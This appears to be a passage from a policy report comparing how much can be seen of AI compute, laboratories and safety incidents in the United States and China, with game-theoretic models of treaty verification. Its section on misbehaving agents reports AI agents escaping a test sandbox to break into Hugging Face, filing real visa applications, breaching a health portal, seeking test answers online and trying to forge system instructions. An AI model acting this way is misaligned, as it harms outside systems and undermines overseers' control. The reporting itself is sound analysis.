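Epoch AI estimates cost by multiplying power by a fixed $38 billion per gigawatt, which puts an Abilene building at about $4 billion. This indicates the scale of investment, but because the estimate is calculated from power, it cannot show whether OpenAI's partners spent the money they promised.

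### Chinese sites and Chinese paperwork

Satellites can photograph data centers in China as easily as those in the United States. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and uses 170 megawatts for its computers. That is about 7 percent of the compute at Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. The estimate relies on satellite images, a cooling model, company disclosures and what is known about Huawei's chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* also draws on regulatory filings. Without such filings for Horinger, it is much harder to check the estimate or learn what Huawei will build next. An unconfirmed report says the campus could grow to 50 buildings.

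The $6.4 billion cost given for Horinger comes from the same rate of $38 billion per gigawatt. Huawei uses its own chips and pays Chinese construction wages, so the actual cost could be quite different.

Chinese state-owned companies and local governments publish notices inviting bids for equipment. In July 2025, a company owned by the Binhai county government in Jiangsu province asked for 48 servers containing a total of 384 Nvidia H200 chips, for delivery by the end of the year. American rules barred the export of those chips to China.

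That month, Bloomberg's reporters used investment approvals, tenders and company filings to uncover a much larger plan for 39 data centers in Xinjiang and Qinghai, in western China, which were expected to use more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, according to The Decoder. About 80,500 of the chips were for one state-owned site in Yiwu County, Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports. Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* reports that the project documents dated from the fourth quarter of 2024 and that Bloomberg's reporters confirmed there was a construction site at Yiwu.

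The documents did not explain how the operators would get the chips. Local officials can approve a project that never gets its equipment, so the 115,000 chips were only planned and do not belong in a count of China's compute. The investigation is better evidence that a closed state leaves records, which in this case were public at least half a year before a foreign reporter wrote about them.

The Chinese military also buys through public notices. In 2021 researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied nearly 350 AI-related equipment contracts that the military and state-owned defense companies had awarded in 2020. A second study, in 2022, identified 97 AI chips in military purchase records and found that American companies had designed nearly all of them. These records omit whatever the military bought in secret, and 97 chips would fill fewer than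 two racks in a modern data center. But the records revealed a gap in export controls that Chinese officials did not want to publicize.

Dodge and Hochberg argue that computing time cannot be inspected and that the visibility a treaty needs is impossible with AI. Yet they support their warning about weak export controls with a Reuters review of more than 50 Chinese tenders, in which at least 11 buyers sought restricted American chips through cloud services. They are probably right that nobody can learn from a tender what a chip is computing, but a tender can still reveal who is seeking the chips.

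### Adding up China's compute

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, tries to count every chip available to Chinese companies, including those they rent abroad. Its total is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and most of the data runs to the end of 2025.

| Source of compute | Central estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
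| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The low and high ends of the range for the total are almost exactly the sums of the four low figures and the four high figures. If the four errors were independent, they would rarely all fall on the same side, and the 90 percent range would be narrower. But some errors could easily be correlated. If Chinese companies bought fewer smuggled chips than estimated, they may also have needed chips less and rented less computing power.

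Estimates of China's legal chip imports have the smallest margin of error because the sellers are American companies that report their sales to shareholders. After Washington first restricted AI chip exports in October 2022, Nvidia made special versions for the Chinese market, so researchers did not have to guess what share of a chip's worldwide sales went to China. Foreign supply therefore makes China's compute easier to measure than if China made all its own chips, as the Soviet Union did with its missiles.

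The United States has weakened this source of information by restricting sales. Sales of the H20, the last of Nvidia's main China-only chips, stopped in April 2025, and Chinese companies turned to smugglers, foreign clouds and domestic suppliers, whose compute is harder to count. The restrictions may still be justified, since their purpose is to limit Chinese compute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more compute than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029. That would also be more than ChinaTalk's entire estimate, although American officials would know roughly how many chips had gone there.

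### Smuggled, rented and homemade chips

Researchers estimate chip smuggling to China by extrapolating from the cases that come to light. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. ChinaTalk's simulation for 2025 originally gave a median of 240,000 H100-equivalents. The median rose to 312,000 after news broke of an alleged scheme by executives of Supermicro, a server maker, to sell China $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Because a single criminal case raised it by 30 percent, the estimate is not very secure.

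Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reporting already account for nearly 300,000, so ChinaTalk's low estimate of 193,500 looks too low. Much of the evidence about China's secret imports therefore came from courts and newspapers in open societies.

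Some of the evidence also comes from Chinese customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap does not prove smuggling, because two countries' customs figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as classifying goods differently, but a lot of servers would have to be misclassified to explain it.

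Rented compute is the largest and least certain part of ChinaTalk's total. Chinese companies use data centers in Southeast Asia, such as one in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle provides for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. They also rent from American, European and other Asian cloud companies. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers how much of their compute served companies based in China, and none would say. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025 were available to rent. If ChinaTalk's figure is right, Chinese companies had rented about a ninth of them.

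American secrecy is therefore partly responsible for the largest gap in the estimate of China's computing power. The US government could narrow that gap without China's help by requiring cloud companies to report their foreign customers, as the Biden administration proposed in January 2024.

The value of rented chips is also disputed. ChinaTalk said that Chinese companies probably could not use them for large training runs because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader replied that the delay matters little, and that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad probably matter more. The reader seems to be right about the delay, at least for a run inside one data center, where the chips mostly need to communicate with one another.

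Some Chinese chipmakers have told investors how many chips they have shipped, and several planned to sell shares to the public, which would require them to publish a prospectus. Huawei's output is harder to estimate and matters much more. ChinaTalk attributes to Huawei about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents that China produced.

Outsiders can estimate how much AI computing power Huawei produces from the memory it needs, because each AI chip requires high-bandwidth memory, which China makes in small amounts. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get 9 times as much computing from each gigabyte, so it says Huawei's output could be around 1 percent of Nvidia's that year. For 2026, it puts the figure at under 4 percent. These estimates would be too low if Huawei had a large hidden stock of foreign memory, but the group calculates that even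 smuggling in ten times its domestic supply in 2028 would raise Huawei's output to only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

### How far the totals differ

Several other estimates of China's compute exist, but they do not all count the same thing.

| Estimate | Date | What it covers | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, a market research firm | End of 2024 | Compute in China | About 0.7 million |
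| Chinese official speech | End of 2025 | Compute in China | About 1.6 million, if measured as IDC does |
| Epoch AI | End of 2025 | Compute in China | About 2 million |
| ChinaTalk, counting chips | Mostly end of 2025 | Compute in China, and with rentals | 1.8 million, and 2.8 million |
| ChinaTalk, from demand | 2026 | Compute that Chinese AI needs | 2.8 million |

Estimates of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025 agree more closely than one might expect. ChinaTalk's total is much higher than Epoch AI's only because it includes rented chips. They agree partly because ChinaTalk took its figures for legal imports and Huawei from Epoch AI. ChinaTalk also published a separate estimate, based on how many chips Chinese companies would need for the models they train and run. That estimate was made without knowledge of the other result, but *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that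 its method involved more guesswork and that both results could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

Chinese statistics are hard to use even when the government publishes them. A speech on the website of China's National Data Administration gave the country's AI compute as 1.59 million petaflops, or quadrillions of calculations per second. A chip can do roughly twice as many calculations with shorter, less precise numbers, so the total means little unless the precision is stated. An H100 does about one petaflop at 16-bit precision, so the figure would equal about 1.6 million H100s at 16-bit but only about 800,000 at 8-bit. Chinese officials also set a 2025 target of 300,000 petaflops, but at 32-bit precision (Hanso 2025, *More than Meets the AI*), so the two figures cannot be compared directly.

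### What share of each country's compute researchers can find

Estimating a country's total computing power is easier than finding the individual computers. Pilz and colleagues gathered public information on about 500 AI supercomputers and estimated that these made up 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. Their data covered 14 percent of IDC's total for China in 2020, 10 percent in 2023 and 20 percent in 2024. They had no comparable total for the United States, so they estimated American coverage from chip production and company purchases.

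The dataset had different gaps in each country. It included 43 percent of Meta's H100s but about 5 percent of Google's and none of Apple's. It included 3 percent of ByteDance's advanced Nvidia chips and none of Tencent's. Companies such as Meta sometimes announce large systems to impress investors, while Google has little reason to publicize chips it makes for itself. Chinese companies had another reason to stay quiet, since an announcement could attract American regulators.

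The later American figures are much better. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) listed 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI compute. By December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its expanded list covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites were still American. If all of them had been, they would have held about 64 percent of the compute in the United States (46 ÷ 72), so the list's real share of American compute is probably somewhat lower. Horinger holds about 4 percent of the compute in China.

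The two countries differ most in how much can be seen of their plans. American companies file permits and promise investors new buildings years ahead. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) charted planned AI computing clusters through 2030 but left China out because they had too little information. They also treated the figures for China's existing clusters as a lower bound. The Xinjiang approvals show that some Chinese plans are public, but someone has to find them county by county.

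### Chinese sources that have closed

China used to regularly submit its supercomputers to the Top500, an international ranking of the fastest machines, and for several years it had the fastest one. The United States responded to some Chinese supercomputer announcements with sanctions because it suspected military use. In 2019 and 2021 it put several Chinese computer companies and national supercomputing centers on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell them. China stopped submitting systems in 2022, and Pilz and colleagues think the sanctions were the likely cause.

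Other databases have restricted foreign access since then. In April 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, suspended many foreign universities' access to its dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Around the same time Wind, a Chinese financial data company, stopped giving some overseas customers its company registration records, which analysts had used to identify businesses' owners. These restrictions affect all research on China, and specialists looking for an AI data center can lose access to both engineers' theses describing the system and records of the company that owns it.

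So far the closures have reduced coverage less than one would expect. Pilz and colleagues added fewer Chinese systems for 2021 and 2022, but the number rose again for 2024, when those systems made up their highest share of IDC's total in the series. Local governments still wanted to attract investors and bidders, regardless of what officials in Beijing preferred.

Chinese websites removed information after foreign reports cited them, and some served malware to visitors. Pilz and colleagues therefore withheld their method for finding Chinese systems and any details that would identify the systems, although they offer the method on request. Readers have to trust the researchers about many Chinese sites, whereas anyone can repeat the calculation for a building in Abilene from public sources.

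## What can be seen inside American and Chinese AI laboratories

Permits and customs records can show that a company has 50,000 chips in one building, but not what its engineers do with them. Outsiders learn that mostly from the laboratories, which may publish their training methods, models, safety test results and accounts of what went wrong. Chinese laboratories tend to be more open than American ones about methods and models, and less open about tests and accidents.

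### Methods and models

A trained AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run, alter and test the model without asking the company that made it. On 17 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Moonshot planned to let anyone download the weights within ten days. American companies keep even their less advanced models closed, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*.

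American and Chinese laboratories differ almost as much in what they disclose about training. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it refused to disclose the model's size, hardware, data or training method, citing competition and safety, and the leading American laboratories have largely kept to that policy. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model gave the number and type of chips (2,048 Nvidia H800s) and the length of the final training run, and described the model's design in detail.

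A company can publish its models' weights and keep much else to itself, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* points out. In 2025 researchers at Stanford and elsewhere scored 13 AI companies on 100 kinds of disclosure, and the average score was 40. DeepSeek and Alibaba, like OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, disclosed nothing about the energy they used to build their models. That information would have helped outsiders estimate how much computing power the companies used.

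The grades below come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to judge evidence available by 3 June. "Risk assessment" covers tests for dangerous capabilities and access for outside testers. "Information sharing" includes reporting serious incidents.

| Laboratory | Weights | Training methods | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
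|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Withheld | Mostly withheld | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI (US) | Withheld | Mostly withheld | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind (US) | Withheld | Mostly withheld | C+ | B− |
| Z.ai (China) | Published for GLM-5.2 | Technical papers | F | D |
| Alibaba (China) | Published for many Qwen models | Technical papers | F | D |
| DeepSeek (China) | Published for V4 | Detailed technical papers | F | D− |
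| Moonshot AI (China) | Published for Kimi K3 | Technical papers | Not graded | Not graded |

These three companies account for the American lead on safety disclosure. xAI got a D for information sharing, the same as Z.ai and Alibaba, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai answered the institute's survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, which may have lowered their grades. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

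### Safety tests

Five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety results, according to a Concordia AI count in The Korea Times. The count used a generous standard, since one report in twelve months was enough.

According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match published safety results to 31 of them, and only nine of those had results by launch day. The share looks worse than it would for powerful models alone because small early models count the same as flagships. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, but it found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of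 control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for at least some of their major models.

Chinese companies may run tests and keep the results private. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the website LessWrong, mentions an anonymous claim that DeepSeek does this before each release. Its author put the chance that DeepSeek's tests met the best standard at less than one in five.

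Published weights partly make up for missing safety reports because outsiders can test the models themselves. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, examined Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and concluded that it probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at the time. A joint American and British evaluation found Kimi K3 roughly equal to the best American models of about six months earlier, according to Lawfare. Chinese officials cannot do the same with Claude because Anthropic keeps the weights private and does not sell access in China. They can read the company's safety reports but cannot check them against the model.

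### When agents misbehave

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Colville notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that the public heard about it from Hugging Face before OpenAI published its own account.

In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load, and the model found the real one. The department processed none of the applications.

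Other governments have also made such incidents public. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorized actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models during its own tests. Nine days later Dong Ting, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, cited the British report in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. An American company that wanted to hide an incident would therefore need its victims and testers to stay silent too.

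Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, looked for Chinese equivalents in the technical papers that Chinese laboratories published in 2026. He found plenty of smaller trouble:

- Moonshot said that early versions of Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems during training.
- Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek reported agents using the network access they had been given to look for answers outside the test.
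- DeepSeek's model also reached the code-sharing site GitHub by a route that was supposed to be closed, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems.

None of the papers described an agent breaking out of a properly secured sandbox or harming somebody else's systems, and no outside evaluator had produced evidence of either.

This could mean that no such incident has happened. If Kimi K3 was six months behind the American frontier, Chinese agents may not yet have been capable of a Hugging Face attack. But Chinese developers can also keep an incident quiet more easily. China's 2025 rules on cybersecurity incidents require companies to report serious ones to the authorities, not to the public, and Colville thinks Chinese victims would also be less likely to speak out. Z.ai has taken down its public list of software vulnerabilities identified by its GLM-5.3 model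 and says it will publish future findings through state databases. According to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the consultancy's technology analyst Kendra Schaefer expects that Beijing would respond to a major incident as it did to COVID-19, by closing itself off rather than sharing what happened.

Chinese secrecy would work best for an accident that stayed inside China. If a Chinese agent broke into Hugging Face, the company could announce it, as it did in July.

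Employees of American AI companies have disclosed information that the companies would not. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from warning about risks. That September, William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told a Senate subcommittee that for long periods he and hundreds of colleagues could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced models. Satellites could not have detected this weakness, and knowing about it would have been valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

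American companies try to limit public criticism by their employees. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticized Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They also found no public whistleblowing policy at the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Chinese engineers may have the same complaints as American ones, but a censor can remove a public letter before any foreigner reads it.

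Reporters can sometimes find out about closed meetings in China. In July 2026 Reuters revealed that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models (CNAS, 2026). Leaks in the United States can go further because Congress may take them up. In October *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed a former executive at a large Nvidia customer was a Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that by early December lawmakers had questioned Huang at two hearings, one of them public.

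Public share offerings have begun to provide information about AI laboratories in both countries. Anthropic filed for one in October 2026. Z.ai and MiniMax are already listed, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* described their offering documents as a new source on how Chinese developers think about safety.

### What each government knows about its own laboratories

After their September 2026 summit, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin, writing in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, point out that both governments first have to get the information from their own companies.

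On paper, the Chinese government can see more inside its AI laboratories than the American government can. A company that offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China may have to file with regulators and pass a security assessment before launch. Regulators can also inspect its training data and algorithms. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the main gap in these rules is that they apply to public services, and publishing a model's weights may not count as one. The rules would presumably also exclude a model that a company uses only internally.

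Chinese regulators also focus mainly on political and social content. It accounts for the overwhelming majority of the testing work required of companies, according to Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment. In 2023 some companies held back models for three to six months while officials worked out the first approvals, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. The system could fairly easily be adapted to test for cyberattack risks, and Sheehan thinks China is better prepared to do that than the United States was. But Lee and Hedlin say authority is scattered across several agencies, some of which lack the technical skill to judge an advanced model. Many experts who have that skill work at private institutes with no power to demand a company's internal logs.

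No US federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, although some states have passed such laws. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they share it with other partners. The accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September is also voluntary. According to Lee and Hedlin, it sets no deadlines for reporting and does not require companies to notify regulators.

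In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately, and put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a process. The task force is not a regulator, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that did not report an incident. Congress has considered several stricter proposals. One bill with an incident-reporting duty cleared committee over the summer but had not reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Another, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which would require developers to report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Democrats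 take control of both houses of Congress in January, but any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

The US government can act quickly once it knows about a danger. In June the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. But the main American testing agency has a budget of only $15 million a year, against nearly $90 million for its British counterpart, and it relies heavily on voluntary company disclosures and press reports to learn about accidents. Chinese officials can read much of the same material.

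### How much published weights reveal about unreleased work

The weights of a Chinese model reveal how capable it was at release and how much computing power it needs to run, but not its training data, the failed experiments, or whether the company has a better unreleased model. Training reports may also omit parts of a project. DeepSeek's cost figure of about $5.6 million for V3 covered only the final training run, not earlier research, though many readers took it for the cost of the whole project.

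A published model proves that a laboratory can build something at least that capable. Whether it can do much better depends on its reasons for holding back. Chinese companies have had good commercial reasons to release their best work. Moonshot had so few chips that it stopped taking new subscribers three days after launching Kimi K3, according to Scientific American. Releasing the weights let other companies run the model on their own machines. A company that short of chips would also struggle to train a much stronger model in secret. The gap between the best published and unpublished Chinese models is therefore probably small for now, perhaps a matter of months, though nobody outside the companies can measure it.

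American companies sometimes disclose more than Chinese companies do about models they hold back. While Anthropic was still restricting access to its Mythos system, it reported that the system had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities. A foreign government could therefore learn that a dangerous American model existed without being able to test it, whereas most of what it learns about Chinese models comes from the ones it can download.

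Chinese releases may soon become less informative. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe an emerging system in which companies could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. In October the government proposed export controls that could cover open models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is showing that it can stop the releases but is not doing so now. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* also says the controls do not mean the end of open weights. Even partial restrictions would hide the models that matter most to a rival.

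Americans remain suspicious despite the present openness. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet people in Washington still worry that China has a secret advantage. She considers this worry more psychological than technical. She is probably right about the present, but the worry will be much harder to dismiss once China keeps its strongest models at home.

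## Whether unequal visibility binds the open side more tightly

If China keeps its strongest AI models at home, American officials will have less evidence for judging a Chinese promise to limit AI. Some critics think the United States should refuse any such deal because it would be the only party to keep its word. Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank, put the chance that a treaty would actually limit advanced work in autocratic states at "essentially zero."

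Skeptics of AI agreements with China expect Beijing to do more than cheat. They say China has a record of taking the benefits of trade agreements while using state power to stop its partners from enforcing the obligations. They also argue that inspections help the side that breaks a treaty, since it can study its rival's weapons while hiding its own, and that slowing everyone down favors China because it is behind in chips and in the best models. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026) applies a similar argument to a century of treaties, and its foreword calls their results "predictably disadvantageous for the United States." David Sacks, who says that nobody can verify Chinese promises on AI, warned Americans not to "hand the whole ball game to China," the Associated Press reported.

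This case combines two mechanisms, hidden cheating and domestic law. Better inspection would reduce cheating but would not affect domestic law. China's lag is a separate matter, because a limit would help whichever side was behind even if everyone obeyed it.

### When hidden cheating pays

Suppose a government gains *G* from a violation that nobody discovers, loses *L* if somebody does, and faces a chance *p* of discovery. On average, cheating pays when

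(1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*, or *p* < *G*/(*G* + *L*).

With the earlier gain of 1 and penalty of 3, a side benefits on average from cheating whenever the chance of discovery is below 0.25. All the numbers in this calculation are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

The earlier example gave Orland, the open society, an 80 percent chance of exposing a secret training run within a year. Grimes's leak rates suggest that this was too high, so suppose the chance is 60 percent in Orland and 10 percent in Corvia, the closed society. Now add a treaty that sends inspectors to both countries, with an independent 30 percent chance of finding a violation. A cheater's chance of escaping both the leaks and the inspectors is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 in Orland and 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 in Corvia.

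| | Orland (open) | Corvia (closed) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of discovery without inspectors | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Average return from cheating | −1.4 | +0.6 |
| Chance of discovery with inspectors | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| Average return from cheating | −1.9 | −0.5 |

Without inspectors, the treaty deters Orland but lets Corvia gain by cheating, as the critics say. Adding the same inspections in both countries changes only Corvia's incentive, because Orland was already deterred. Even inspections with a one-in-six chance of finding a violation would be good enough, because they would raise Corvia's total chance of detection to 25 percent.

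This assumes that the inspectors can find things that leaks and spies miss. If Corvia could evade all of them by hiding its chips in a secret tunnel, inspections would add less. In the worst case, the inspectors would find everything that leaks and spies would have found, and the combined chance of detection would be only 30 percent, barely above the threshold.

The size of the gain from cheating matters even more. If *G* is 3, the threshold rises to 0.5, and Corvia would cheat despite the inspections while Orland would not, which is the lopsided treaty Dodge and Hochberg fear. If *G* is 9, the threshold is 0.75 and both countries would cheat. Fear of discovery therefore restrains the two sides unequally only when the gain is moderate. Daley raises the possibility that a large enough lead in AI would give its owner a decisive and lasting advantage. With a gain that large, domestic law might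 be the only restraint on either side.

The gap in detection between Orland and Corvia may also be smaller than this example assumes. At the leak rate from Grimes's FBI case, a secret run known to 500 people would be about as likely to go undetected in Orland as in Corvia, so Orland could also gain by cheating.

Inspections strengthen deterrence more than trust. Suppose each country initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the other has a secret program. By the earlier calculation, a year without a discovery lowers Corvia's estimate for Orland to about 15 percent, but Orland's estimate for Corvia only to 28 percent. With inspections, these estimates fall to 11 and 21 percent. Sacks is right if "verify" means being sure, since even a treaty that made cheating not worth the risk would leave Orland thinking there was a one-in-five chance that Corvia was cheating. But if Orland knew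 that cheating was not worth the risk, it would have a reason to start with a lower estimate.

### False alarms

So far, only guilty governments have been punished. Now suppose an honest government faces a chance *f* of a false accusation and suffers the same loss *L* when it happens. Keeping the treaty then costs *fL* on average, and cheating pays when

*p* < (*G* + *fL*)/(*G* + *L*).

With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the threshold rises from 0.25 to about 0.29, still below Corvia's 0.37. At 20 percent, the threshold is 0.40, and Corvia would again do better by cheating, because it risks punishment even if it complies. The inspections stop deterring Corvia once the false-alarm rate exceeds about 16 percent.

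False alarms also make accusations less convincing. If Orland starts with a 30 percent suspicion, an alarm about Corvia raises it to 76 percent when honest countries face a 5 percent false-alarm rate. At a 20 percent rate, the same alarm raises it only to 44 percent, so punishing Corvia on that evidence would probably be a mistake. A treaty therefore needs a way to check an alarm before anyone acts on it, and the check usually requires more access to Corvia.

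### Why inspectors cost a closed state more

The easiest reply to the critics is that Corvia should admit more inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why Corvia might refuse even if it meant to keep the treaty. Arms races waste money on both sides, so rivals should be able to find a deal that leaves both better off. Fear of cheating cannot fully explain why they seldom do, because a state can prove its honesty by letting its rival inspect.

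Their model has a state that monitors and a state that might arm. In each period the second state can spend *k* on a secret attempt, which succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the monitoring state notices the attempt with probability τ. The second state keeps its word if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ(*W* − *V*).

Here δ, a number below 1, is how much the next period is worth compared with this one. *S* is what both sides together save by avoiding an arms race or war, and it is the most that the monitoring state can offer as a reward without being worse off. *W* is what the second state would get once it had the new weapons, and *V* is what it would get if the deal collapsed.

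The left side is the reward the cheater expects to forfeit. The cheater loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then sees the new weapons, or if it fails and the monitoring state notices. The right side is what the cheater expects to gain. A deal can work only if τ is high enough to make the left side at least as large as the right, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

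Admitting inspectors raises τ, but it may also show the monitoring state how to win a war. That state cannot credibly promise not to use what its inspectors saw. If they see too much, it may prefer to attack or to build weapons designed to exploit what it has learned. Coe and Vaynman call this upper limit on access the security requirement. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection satisfies both requirements. In the example, inspections must have at least a 17 percent chance of catching Corvia. If its generals think anything above 10 percent would expose the country to attack, no treaty will work. If they can tolerate 30 percent, any level from 17 to 30 percent will work.

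Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspections could reveal whether a state was complying and nothing else, some deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapons were. But they assume that a state can do only a modest amount of arming before its rival can react. That fits missiles better than AI, where a laboratory might finish and copy a forbidden model before anyone could respond. They also leave out false alarms because they think a modest rate would not change the basic result, though they accept that a high rate would make deals harder.

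A state's openness determines what else inspectors might find. Coe and Vaynman compare a state with a free press, where private companies own the inspected sites, with one where the government controls the press and the military owns the sites. Inspectors would tell the first state's rivals little they did not already know. In the second state, they might discover weak forces, a failing economy, corruption or unrest in the army, so that state has more to lose from the same inspection.

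In a 1951 study of disarmament, which Coe and Vaynman cite, the CIA judged that the United States would learn relatively more from general inspections because the Soviet system was so closed. This undercuts Dodge and Hochberg's claim that inspections mainly educate the cheater. The CIA made an exception for atomic research, where it expected the Soviet Union to gain heavily. The exception applies to AI as well, because American laboratories keep their training methods secret even though they work in an open society.

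### Two governments that feared inspectors

Iraq is the clearest case of a closed state that suffered for resisting inspectors. By 1996 Saddam Hussein had suspended his nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs, but he kept obstructing the United Nations inspectors looking for them. The United States was then trying to overthrow him. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

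The most disputed sites were Saddam's palaces, where he lived and which were large enough to hide weapons work. Inspectors also needed access to the Special Security Office, which had been responsible for hiding the weapons programs and ran his bodyguard. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he still had the weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

American suspicion had some basis. Iraq had concealed most of its biological program until Saddam's son-in-law defected, and it planned to resume work on the weapons once sanctions ended. Postwar investigators also thought Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had them. Coe and Vaynman reject that explanation, citing Gregory Koblentz, who found no evidence for it. Either way, secrecy did not get Iraq a favorable bargain.

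The other government was Britain's. In the early 1930s, the great powers discussed limits on armies and air forces, and France insisted on inspections. The Admiralty warned that inspectors might reveal that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level," which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. British ministers also worried that France would see how little Britain's promise to defend it was worth. The powers reached no agreement on armies and air forces, but they did limit battleships, because these took years to build in the open and spies and newspapers could report on them.

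Britain had a free press and an elected parliament, yet it feared inspectors for much the same reason as Khrushchev did. The most important factor is whether the inspected places contain valuable secrets, and a closed society usually has more such secrets. Coe and Vaynman suggest that two open rivals should find it easier to reach agreements than pairs that include a closed state, but they don't test this. Testing it may be hard because few pairs of open societies have been serious military rivals.

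Their interwar evidence also weakens one of Dodge and Hochberg's examples. Allied inspectors closely supervised German disarmament after the Treaty of Versailles, and British and French officials believed the supervision worked. The British began to worry as the Allies withdrew it in the 1920s. Intrusive inspection could therefore reveal what Germany was doing, but the Allies could impose it only because Germany had lost the war.

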